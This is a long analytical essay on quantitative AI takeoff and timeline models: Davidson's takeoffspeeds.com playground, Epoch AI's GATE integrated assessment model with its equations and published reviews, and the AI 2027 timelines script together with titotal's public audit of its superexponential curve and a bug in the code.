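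The defaults influence users in a similar way. Kokotajlo advises users to go through the five or ten most important inputs, change the ones they disagree with and leave the others alone. This is sensible, but users who do it accept Davidson's view on more than 50 questions that most of them have never considered. Kokotajlo changed three inputs, and the February 2025 update changed about ten. The forum critic worries that such large reports anchor people's estimates and that people then argue in the report's vocabulary. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is on takeoffspeeds.com. An easy experiment would be to give users different presets and compare their final estimates.

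The first result users see also looks more certain than it is. The best-guess run reaches full automation in 2040 and does not show the wide spread of dates and takeoff lengths in the stored Monte Carlo analysis. That analysis is on the same website, but it uses Davidson's inputs, so it does not show the spread for a user who enters new values. The stored aggressive analysis helps only users whose views are close to it. A playground could reduce this problem by running even a hundred random samples around the user's values, enough to give a rough range.

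These limits are common to web playgrounds, including the one for the later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Whoever builds the form decides which disagreements a reader can express. The critic's edited curve shows that a structural change sometimes needs little code, but readers could not make that change through the form. The most useful addition might be a few switches between rival equations, though each switch would double the number of versions to test.

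A web page also lasts only as long as someone maintains it. The update's author was able to run new scenarios on takeoffspeeds.com in early 2025. A development copy of the site still serves the description of the equations and the Monte Carlo tables, but stored pages like these can load even after the calculator has stopped working. Preserving a result would require saving the input file together with the version of the code. Although the model's default settings are now outdated, a later reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* on the Alignment Forum calls it "still (unfortunately)" the best model of takeoff in the world and urges people to play around with it.

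## GATE: a planner who optimizes the whole path

In Davidson's simulator, investment follows rules he set in advance, whether or not it pays off. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, launched in March 2025, instead calculates how much the world would invest in AI each year if a single planner could foresee the results for decades and wanted to make people as well off as possible.

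*GATE* is an integrated assessment model that joins a model of AI development to a model of economic growth. Integrated assessment models are best known from climate economics, where they join a model of the climate to a model of the economy. In *GATE*, investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment.

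### From compute to automated tasks

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises in a straight line with each order of magnitude of effective compute, C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(C₁ / C₀)

f₀ is the share at the start, about 10%. C₀ is the compute at which the share begins to rise, and C₁ is the compute at which AI can do everything. The share stays at f₀ below C₀ and at 100% above C₁.

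C₁ is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP by default, a figure based on Cotra's biological anchors. That is 10.8 OOMs above the largest training run of early 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Users set C₀ indirectly, through a "FLOP gap fraction", which is the share of those 10.8 OOMs that lies between C₀ and C₁. The default of 55% makes the gap 5.9 OOMs and puts C₀ at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. Each OOM within the gap automates another 15% of tasks.

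On takeoffspeeds.com, it is easy to lower the training requirement without narrowing the gap. *GATE* mostly avoids this problem by expressing the gap as a fraction, so lowering the requirement to 10³³ FLOP automatically narrows the gap to 4 orders of magnitude.

The protection is incomplete because C also counts the benefit of letting AI think longer. By default, extra thinking is worth up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. With a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and a gap fraction of 80%, both within Epoch AI's ranges, the formula gives a starting share of about 26% instead of 10%.

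In *GATE*, AI can think longer to do a task that needs ten times as much training as the largest run so far, but each unit of work then takes 100 times as much computation. Even without this extra thinking, doing one person's work for a year takes 10¹⁵ FLOP for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest. The 10²⁸ FLOP a year available at the start could run ten trillion "digital workers" on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest. AI may therefore be able to do a task long before it is worth using for that task.

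### From automated tasks to output

Output, Y, depends on work, W, and physical capital, K:

Y = A × W^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

A, the productivity of everything else, stays constant. F stands for land and natural resources. By default, its weight, μ, is zero, and α is 0.35. W combines the work done on all tasks, using the same kind of CES function as Davidson. Its ρ is −0.65, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. On automated tasks, *GATE* sums digital and human workers.

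These formulas limit how much automation can raise output. The table compares economies in which AI does unlimited work on its share of tasks with one in which people do everything. In the last column, capital grows in proportion to output.

| Share automated | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Workers move and capital keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
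| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times | 345 times |

*GATE* lets workers either change tasks freely, which is the default, or never change tasks, with no option in between. At 50% automation, this choice matters less than whether capital has had time to catch up.

### What the planner chooses

The decision-maker in *GATE* is a social planner, an imaginary figure whom economists use to work out the best use of a whole economy's resources. The planner maximizes

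∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

where c(t) is consumption per person in year t. β discounts future welfare by 5% a year, and g is population growth of 0.25% a year. η is 1.45, which means that an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The planner is therefore reluctant to make people poorer now for the sake of a much richer future, but will do so if the return is high enough.

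Two main constraints limit the choices:

consumption + chips + other capital + hardware research + software research ≤ Y

compute for training + compute for running AI ≤ total effective compute

The planner also can't assign more people than exist, or use AI on tasks it can't yet do.

Research spending determines how quickly efficiency grows:

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (share of the distance to the ceiling that remains)

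S is software efficiency, I is research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match current growth of about 70% a year. λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. Hardware research follows an equation of the same form, but better hardware improves only new chips, while better software improves every chip in use.

Adjustment costs stop the planner from buying all the chips at once. In the formula below, x is the year's new chips as a fraction of the existing stock, and the cost is a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at current prices:

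cost = ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ × a)

With the default values, a = 2 years and χ = 4, the cost rises steeply.

| New chips, as a share of existing stock | Cost without friction | Cost with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (replaces the year's worn-out chips) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 200% | 2 | 78 |

Adding 200% to the existing stock of chips in one year costs almost eight times as much as adding 100%. A far-sighted planner will therefore start buying chips before AI can use them profitably, while a simulator that reacts only to the current state of AI won't. Ordinary capital has milder adjustment costs, which rise with the square of investment.

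### How the search works

An invented example shows how optimizing differs from stepping forward under fixed rules. An economy produces 100 units this year and will produce 100 next year, plus r units for every unit it spends on chips now. Welfare is the logarithm of this year's consumption plus 0.95 times the logarithm of next year's. If r is 1.1, the best investment is about 2 units. If r is 2 because next year's AI will be far more useful, the best investment is about 23 units. A simulator that always invests 2% of output would spend 2 units in both cases.

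*GATE* finds its answer by gradient descent. The program starts with a guess, such as 2 units in this example, and calculates whether investing slightly more or slightly less would raise welfare. It moves the guess in the better direction and repeats until further changes make almost no difference or it reaches a limit on attempts.

The real search adjusts 800 numbers at once, five choices for each of 160 years. Four of the five divide output among consumption and four kinds of investment, and the fifth divides compute between training and running AI. Formulas then determine which tasks people and digital workers do. The program still has to step through all 160 years to score each plan, so the optimizer contains a simulator that lacks only a spending rule.

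The published results cover the first 80 years, but the search runs past that point. If it stopped there, the planner would cut investment as the end approached, because nothing afterwards would count. *GATE* reports that using horizons beyond 160 years hardly changed the solutions.

The appendix on the solution names no programming language or library and gives no running time. Elsewhere in the technical report, Epoch AI says the results arrive in real time. It warns that the search may not converge for extreme inputs, in which case the playground usually displays an error. A wrong answer without an error is more worrying. To check for this, Epoch AI advises users who get an unintuitive result to change the inputs slightly. A large change in the result would point to a failure of the search.

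Gradient descent can also stop at a local optimum, a plan that every small change makes worse even though a very different plan would be better. This could happen in *GATE* because, with the default settings, the share of automated tasks doesn't rise until the largest training run is about 230 times larger than in early 2025. If a plan never gets near this point, a little more training reduces output and automates nothing, so the search won't add more. A first guess with plenty of training would avoid the problem, but the appendix doesn't specify the first guess. It still contains a drafting note about adding whatever the program does to avoid local optima, but that description seems to be missing.

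### What optimization made expensive

Epoch AI is fairly explicit about why it simplified the model, and it often gives more than one reason.

| Simplification | Is computation a stated reason? | Other stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One planner, no rival companies | Yes | Avoids arbitrary assumptions about markets |
| No productivity growth outside AI | Yes | Could make future consumption grow without limit |
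| A planner who underrates research never revises the plan | Yes | None |
| Workers move freely or not at all | Partly, because work and investment decisions would depend on each other | The extremes are clearer to analyse |
| No distinction between physical and cognitive tasks | Yes | Little good data |
| No new kinds of work | Yes | Labour markets are not the model's focus |
| Data is not an input | No | Would complicate the model |
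| One measure of all algorithmic progress | No | Researchers know too little about how improvements differ |

Rival companies are hard for an optimizer to handle because each company's best plan depends on the others' plans. The program would have to solve each company's problem in turn and repeat until no company would change its plan. But computational difficulty doesn't fully explain the choice of a planner, which also has a justification in economic theory. Competitive and complete markets produce the same result as the planner, except where companies ignore their effects on others.

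The clearest case of computational limits shaping *GATE* is its treatment of mistaken expectations. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research, because companies capture only part of its benefits. The program solves the whole problem with understated returns to research, then simulates the economy with the true returns. The planner keeps to its original plan for decades, even though results keep exceeding its expectations. Letting the planner reconsider every year would be more realistic, but Epoch AI rejected this because it would take much more computation, with up to 80 solutions for an 80-year run instead of one.

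Another setting makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The planner might see a 50% chance that AI stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance of full automation. Once AI passes half, the planner rules out the first possibility and invests more. But the true limit is always the highest one on the list. The planner in *GATE* can be too cautious, but can't invest heavily in full automation and then discover that it's impossible, so the model can't represent an AI investment bubble.

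Users can study a cap on training runs or a tax on chips, but the planner knows about a permanent cap from the first year and prepares for it. To make the cap a surprise, a programmer would need to solve the model only twice, first without the cap and then with it, starting the second solution from the state of the economy in the year the cap arrives.

Monte Carlo simulation requires solving the model thousands of times. If one solution took a minute, Davidson's 10,000 draws would occupy a single processor for about a week. The work is easy to divide among many computers, but someone would also have to find the runs in which the search had failed. Epoch AI promises in its documentation to provide a sensitivity analysis later. The playground instead has presets that set parameters to their median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile values.

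### Fast growth and its causes

The launch post for *GATE* summarizes the result as large investments in AI followed by economic growth. The growth was stronger than Epoch AI had expected. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI says it was also surprised by how soon explosive growth arrived in the model and how well the result held up under different assumptions. It concludes that "Baumol effects", in which the slowest-improving tasks hold back the whole economy, are overrated.

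The formulas help explain this. Going from 20% to 50% automation takes about 2 OOMs of effective compute, or four years if compute grows by half an OOM a year, the average rate in Davidson's toy calculation. Over those four years, the ceiling on output rises by 21% a year if capital stays fixed and by 35% a year if it keeps pace. World output currently grows by about 3% a year. Actual growth in the model would be lower than these ceilings because AI can't do unlimited work, but it could be well below them and still far exceed today's rate.

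According to Epoch AI, the most important inputs are the training requirement, the gap fraction and the returns to research. The next table shows the effect of varying the training requirement across Epoch AI's range. It uses a simplified calculation in which training compute grows by half an OOM a year from the start of 2025, whereas *GATE*'s planner would choose the growth rate.

| Training requirement, FLOP | Gap, OOMs | Years until automation starts to rise | Years until full automation |
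|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 4.0 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| 10³⁶·⁵ (default) | 5.9 | 4.7 | 16.6 |
| 10⁴¹ | 8.4 | 8.8 | 25.6 |

The results are least useful at the two ends of the simulation. At the beginning, the planner can move straight to the best investment path, so the model's early spending may differ greatly from what companies actually spend. A large difference could mean that companies are investing too little or that the model overestimates the returns on AI investment, and the results don't show which. At the other end, spending on training falls to zero once AI can do every task that people do. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI could go on to do valuable work beyond human ability, and expects the model to predict poorly from around the point of full automation onward. It trusts *GATE* much more for general patterns than for numbers, and does not present the results as its own forecasts.

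### Two published reviews

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours reading the paper and commenting on the PDF, skipping or skimming some sections. He thought the model showed better than earlier ones how money from automation pays for more chip factories. But he wasn't convinced that its many additional details mattered. For example, he asked whether including the compute for running AI affected the results.

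His main objection was that *GATE* makes "fatal assumptions" about the hardest questions in takeoff, which amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He is right about research, because money is its only input in the equations, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. With λ at 0.14, ten times the budget makes progress only 38% faster. In Davidson's simulator, AI does research tasks itself, and this feedback is one of the main reasons its takeoff is short. *GATE* treats investment with more sophistication than the simulator does, but its treatment of AI research is weaker. Users could raise λ to make research respond more to spending, but it would do so from the first year, before AI could do the research.

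Greenblatt was also unsure how the model handles falling returns as software approaches its limits. The last term of the research equation accounts for them. With the default ceiling of a 10,000-fold improvement, the first tenfold improvement cuts the growth rate by a quarter, in addition to the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find. He may have missed the term because he read quickly, or because the equation is one of dozens.

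Greenblatt also tried the website. It was slow, and he first thought it was broken because nothing clearly showed that a simulation was running. One of his runs never finished. He found that the 95th percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median view. This difference is larger than it sounds if the preset moves many inputs to their 95th percentile at once. Its result should then be far more extreme than the 95th percentile of a Monte Carlo simulation, where high and low draws partly cancel out. He suspected that no setting of the inputs could reproduce his view.

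The economist Ben Golub was much more positive, calling *GATE* an impressive achievement that a leading economics journal might publish. He particularly liked its distinction between software and hardware improvements, and knew of no earlier model that made it. His biggest reservation was that ρ never changes. An AI that makes experienced staff more valuable today might replace or supervise them in ten years, and he thought such a change could alter the model's main predictions.

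Golub wanted Epoch AI to study taxes and subsidies on AI investment, which he thought would be easy to add to the planner's problem. He also questioned whether the world really invests too little in AI research, as *GATE*'s optional setting assumes. Companies don't receive all the benefits of their research, but they also don't bear all of its risks.

He found the curves on the website too jagged and suggested smoothing them, as long as Epoch AI disclosed the smoothing. But a planner who dislikes swings in consumption and faces steep costs for sudden investment should usually choose a smooth path. The jaggedness could come from the coarse grid, which divides all the tasks into only 20 groups when assigning digital workers. It could also mean that the search stopped before reaching the best plan, and smoothing the curves would hide evidence of that.

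Neither reviewer mentions reading the code. Epoch AI published both reviews and thanked both men. Parts of the final report seem to respond to Golub. The report describes its treatment of ρ as "quite simplified" and cites the paper he recommended on the subject. Golub had also disputed the description of AI as accumulating labour, which the report defends as a metaphor. He asked for the solution method to be explained in the main text, but the details are still in the appendix.

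### What the equations reveal without the code

The documentation directs people to the technical report, the playground and an e-mail address for bug reports, but not to source code. Outsiders can still check the printed equations against their descriptions, and several don't match.

- **Adjustment costs.** Epoch AI writes that investing 100% of the existing stock in a year, with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale, loses about 70% of the investment. Its formula gives a loss of 27%, with the other 73% becoming capital. The explanation seems to have swapped the two.
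- **Returns to software research.** The documentation defines these returns as λ/φ and gives a default of 1.25. The technical report's values are 0.14 and 0.32, which give 0.44. The likely reason is that 1.25 refers to research effort and 0.44 to money, which buys effort at a falling rate. But the documentation also tells users that progress runs away above 1 and slows down below it, and the two figures are on opposite sides of that line.
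- **Undervalued research.** As printed, the formula for this setting makes the planner value research more. At a setting of 5, it makes an extra dollar look 4 times as productive. Dividing the result by 5, which the calculus requires, makes the dollar look 20% less productive, as Epoch AI intended.
- **Changing beliefs.** In the example with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the documentation splits the rejected 50% equally, leaving 55% and 45%. The rule in the technical report keeps the other two in proportion, leaving 60% and 40%.

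The program may well be correct in all four places. If it isn't, only the difference in returns would change the default results much. With a φ of 0.32, a tenfold improvement in software more than halves the growth rate before the ceiling has any effect. With a φ of 0.11, which returns of 1.25 imply, the same improvement cuts the growth rate by less than a quarter.

About a year after the launch, Epoch AI set an AI system the task of building a working copy of the *GATE* playground from the technical report and the original web page. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher describes *GATE* as having more than forty parameters and "some clunky variant of gradient descent", with add-ons that can make it especially unstable. Building such a copy requires resolving the discrepancies above, and comparing its output with the original's would show which version Epoch AI's program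 uses.

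## The AI 2027 timelines script and its public audit

Epoch AI published *GATE*'s equations without its source code. By contrast, the team behind AI 2027 released its timelines forecast in April 2025 with a Python script of about 300 lines and long explanations of how it chose the inputs, but almost no equations. Readers soon ran the script, analyzed its code and posted graphs that the team had never made. In June, titotal (2025), a computational physicist with some knowledge of AI, published the longest of these audits, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

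AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The plot requires an AI company to have a "superhuman coder" by March of that year. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when this would really happen, with help from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, and Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR. By their definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computers to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to implement experiments but need not choose them.

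### Extending METR's time horizon

The simpler of the two models extends a trend that METR measured in AI time horizons. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The AI may take much less time. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though the second figure comes from few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic use a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

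The model then needs a horizon at which an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose 10 years of working time, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed were neither top experts nor familiar with the code. Lifland therefore thinks an AI could do very long METR tasks and still fail at ordinary work inside an AI company.

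For each simulated future, the script goes through four steps.

1. It draws a value for each uncertain input. Most values come from lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.
2. It adds up how long the remaining doublings take, plus about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. The total is the base time, which assumes that AI research continues at its 2024 pace.
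3. It moves forward one day at a time. Each day covers more than a day of base time, because AI already helps with research and helps more as the run nears its goal.
4. Once it has covered the whole base time, it subtracts about a month, because companies have better models internally than they release, and records the date.

The pace in step 3 is

pace = (m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x + 1) / 2

where x is the share of the base time already covered. m₀ is the speed of algorithmic progress at the start, compared with progress without AI help, and m₁ is its speed when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's central values are about 1.1 and 8.5. The formula averages the speed of algorithms with 1 because the model attributes half of AI progress to compute, which AI assistance does not speed up. With these values, a run lasts 52% of its base time.

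The table uses Lifland's central values. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings. The calculation leaves out a slowdown in compute and research hiring that the script applies from about 2029. Including it would delay the last row further.

| Growth of the horizon | Lifland's probability | Base time, months | Months until arrival | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
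| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 41 | 20 | December 2026 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45% | 77 | 39 | July 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 172 | 89 | 2032 |

Lifland's published median for this model was August 2027, between the first two rows. A commenter beneath titotal's post noticed that, because the model mixes groups of runs, more uncertainty about an input can make its forecast earlier. The fast runs make up 45% of the total and mostly finish first, so the median falls about a ninth of the way through the middle group. If Lifland had given the middle group wider ranges, its fastest ninth would have finished sooner, and his median would have moved earlier. This explanation is approximate because the groups overlap.

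### A curve that reaches infinity

Growth is superexponential if it is faster than exponential. Many curves fit that description, and the script uses one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

| Doublings | Horizon, in working time | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less |
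|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 hours | 18 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 8 years | 72 | 36.7 |
| 20 | 131 years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 135 | 43.1 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 |

With these inputs, every superexponential run reaches any horizon, however long, by the start of 2029, even before step 3 shortens the wait. titotal rearranged the sum to give the horizon H at time t:

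H = H₀ × (1 − αt / T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T is the length of the first doubling and α is the 10% reduction. The bracket reaches zero when t equals T/α, which is 45 months here. After that the formula returns complex numbers, as titotal found when calculating the horizon for 2030.

Two settings in the script control this assumption. `p_superexponential` is the probability of this kind of growth, and `se_doubling_decay_fraction` is the 0.1. A decay fraction of 0.05 would put the infinite horizon 90 months away, and 0.2 would put it 22.5 months away. In April the script drew most of its inputs from ranges but kept the decay fraction fixed.

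The script's arithmetic also hides the problem. It calculates how long the AI takes to reach a given horizon, which is always a finite number of months. It never calculates the horizon on a given date, which is where the infinity appears. A spreadsheet with one row per month and a column for the horizon would have shown errors from month 45 onward. A script shows only the quantities it is written to print, so the choice of tool probably made this assumption easier to overlook, although one extra plot would have revealed it.

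Peter Johnson, who commented on the forecast in the weeks after its release, made such a plot. The script's main function, `calculate_sc_arrival_year`, calls `calculate_base_time` to do step 2. Johnson separated out `calculate_base_time`, kept only the superexponential runs and plotted their base times, which assume no AI assistance. He fixed the first doubling at about 4 months and varied the required horizon from 1 month to 14,400 months. According to the formula, that entire range changes the base time by only about 11 months, compared with 55 months if every doubling took the same time.

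A Reddit user called mambo-12345, whom titotal credits, also found that the starting horizon had little effect on the most likely arrival date in these runs. Lowering it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds left that date in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds 36 doublings, which lengthen a superexponential run by about 8 months before accounting for AI assistance and a constant-rate run by more than 13 years, so the median moved but the early peak did not.

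Lifland conceded to Johnson that the shape of the graphs looked wrong and that he had implemented superexponential growth "pretty crudely", but he defended the idea. He argued that nobody who believed AI could manage only nanosecond tasks would give a 45% chance to superexponential growth starting immediately, so a user who changes the starting horizon should change the probability too. This is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, but it means that the right probability depends on the starting horizon, even though the two inputs look separate in the settings. Lifland explained this to users only when he updated the forecast.

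### The case for superexponential growth

The main argument for superexponential growth is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. A person who can run a one-month project can probably run a two-month one, while going from one day to two days may be harder. The 10% rule implies that AI developers take about 63% as long to get from one month to two months as from one day to two days. titotal doubts that the argument holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are many more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

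Lifland and Jurkovic also cite the faster doubling since 2024. This supports some kind of speed-up, but it does not favour the 10% curve over other explanations, such as a lasting move to a faster constant rate or a temporary boost from training AI on tasks with many steps.

Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew their argument that shrinking release delays made superexponential growth more plausible, after titotal pointed out that shrinking delays count against it. Companies once waited months between finishing a model and releasing it, and they now seem to wait less. If so, recent releases have come closer together than the advances behind them, and correcting for this lowers the estimated rate of recent progress.

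METR's 11 data points cannot determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fitted closely. One, the superexponential formula, predicted an infinite horizon by 2030. The other also grew faster than exponentially but predicted a horizon of a few months at that date. Lifland replied that the second curve seemed less plausible to him if growth is superexponential at all, but he accepted that his own choice of function was fairly arbitrary.

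In a later comment, titotal asked what could cause the last part of the curve. With the central inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Developers couldn't gain much compute or data in that time, and the curve already excludes help from AI. Another commenter argued that very long horizons are not absurd, because an AI that matches people at everything should match them on a task of any length if given as much time. That is a good reason to expect extremely long horizons eventually, but not to expect infinite ones on a date set only by the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction in each one after it.

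### The second model

Lifland gives more weight to the other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when allowed to keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic treat 1.5 as saturation, which is roughly the score they expect from the best human in eight hours. The model then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and being a superhuman coder. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

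| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The script draws each gap at random, with positive correlations between them, and applies the same AI assistance as the first model. The median total is higher than the sum of the medians because the distributions have long upper tails. The model's median arrival year was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three gave later dates in their overall forecasts, which also covered factors outside the model. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explains that forecasting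 inside a framework makes it hard to consider every factor.

Most of the gaps are guesses, as Lifland and Jurkovic say, and running the script cannot test the reasoning behind them. For the feedback gap, Lifland multiplied three ranges: 1 to 18 months, a factor of 2 to 10, and a share of 10% to 50%. He writes that the AI model o3-mini gave him roughly 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. If the three ranges are independent lognormals, the product is 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2 instead of 6. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but running the script would not reveal it.

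titotal's clearest finding about this model is that the script contains no calculation based on RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic describe fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to past scores, which puts saturation in 2026. In the code, each forecaster simply enters a range of dates. Lifland's runs from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called the description a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised on finding these ranges in a table of the write-up. The complaint that readers would think the fitted curve fed the simulation still stands, and Lifland agreed to make this clearer.

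titotal also criticised the curve itself. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI scores would level off at about 2.0, and they reported that moving this ceiling by 0.25 changed the saturation date by only around half a year. A ceiling of 1.4 would have prevented saturation altogether, because AI would never reach 1.5. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling, it found that AI had almost reached it already. Lifland's answer is convincing here. METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a curve that levels off around 0.5 has to be wrong, however well it fits.

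Because the simulation starts at saturation, the forecasters also have to guess what the doubling time will be by then. Their median guess is about 3 months, a third lower than the current value, partly because growth may be superexponential. But the script applies this lower value to every run, including those in which the doubling time is supposed to stay constant.

Lifland's estimate for the codebase gap also assumes a 3-month doubling time, but in a superexponential run the doublings would be shorter by that stage because the horizon has grown. titotal counts eight further doublings and calculates a doubling time of 1.2 months. Going from the 2.5-hour horizon at saturation to titotal's own figure of 100 hours for the next milestone takes just over five doublings, which gives 1.7 months, so the estimate is inconsistent but by less than titotal says.

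Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version they made before METR published its time horizon research. The model's structure therefore came from the order in which the evidence appeared, and Python did not require it.

### Running the model backwards

Step 3 of the script contained a mistake that showed up when titotal ran the model backward in time. titotal reasoned that 2025 is not a special year, so a formula for AI's help with research should also give sensible answers for earlier years. When run back to 2022, the formula implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools speed up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The gap is wider than it looks, because the 66% applies to total progress, and half of the pace in the formula is compute, which stays constant.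 Algorithmic progress alone has to roughly quadruple for the total to rise by 66%.

The cause is the term m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x. Before the starting date, x is negative, so the term shrinks towards zero the further back the model goes. Researchers without AI tools would then make no algorithmic progress, when they should be working at their normal pace of 1. A commenter on the critique suggested splitting progress into a human part and an AI part, with only the AI part growing exponentially. Lifland replied to titotal that he and Kokotajlo had not had time to look deeply into this section, and that the size of the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

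In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to the forecast saying that the code had a bug. They had meant the speed of algorithmic progress to be

1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^x

which amounts to the commenter's suggestion. Halfway through a run, this gives 1.87 instead of 3.06. With Lifland's central values, a run should last about 65% of its base time instead of 52%. They estimate that the bug affected the median by about nine months, and because it exaggerated AI's help, it made the forecast too early.

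Comparing the written description with the code would not have caught this error, because the faulty code did what the description says. It raised the pace exponentially from its starting value to its final value, which was not what the forecasters intended. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That may be true of some of the plotted curves, but here the demand exposed a real error six months before the forecasters disclosed it.

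The same formula makes the word "exponential" misleading. In the runs it describes, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of research progress, but AI assistance shortens the doublings in calendar time, so the horizon grows superexponentially in these runs too. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to explain this. Johnson also argued that the model counts some evidence twice. If AI assistance has already sped up research, that could explain METR's faster recent trend, and the trend would then be a poor reason to add a second source of acceleration. Lifland thinks the two mechanisms are separate and that a model should include both. Both can exist, but Johnson is right that the same few data points can't fully support each of them.

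### A graph from outside the model

Many readers know the forecast from a graph in AI 2027 that shows the time horizon curving upwards to a superhuman coder in 2027. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, later shared versions with new AI systems added, and Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction. titotal searched the code and found nothing that could have generated the curve. According to the graph's caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the script uses 10%. The original graph also plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fit the curve less well.

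Lifland explained that the team had drawn the curve separately, choosing a 15% reduction so that the superhuman coder would arrive at about the right time. The larger reduction was a crude substitute for AI's help with research. He had planned to replace the curve with a run of the real model but ran out of time before the launch. After titotal's questions, he generated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that the published curve was barely within their range.

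One commenter called the graph deceptive. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for it and put it down to a lack of time. The error affected how people judged the forecast. When new AI systems landed on the graph's curve, which the model had not produced, Alexander and Kokotajlo presented this as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland says the systems would have been slightly above the trend on a correct graph, which would have been slight evidence for dates even earlier than the scenario's.

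### How far the dates moved

Lifland revised both models in an update dated 7 May 2025, which appeared on the website in June. He credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the time horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations to estimate each change's effect in months.

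| Change | Time horizon model | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth can begin later in a run | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for research labour | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about the 10% reduction | +1 | +1 |
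| Total change in the median | +18 | +15 |

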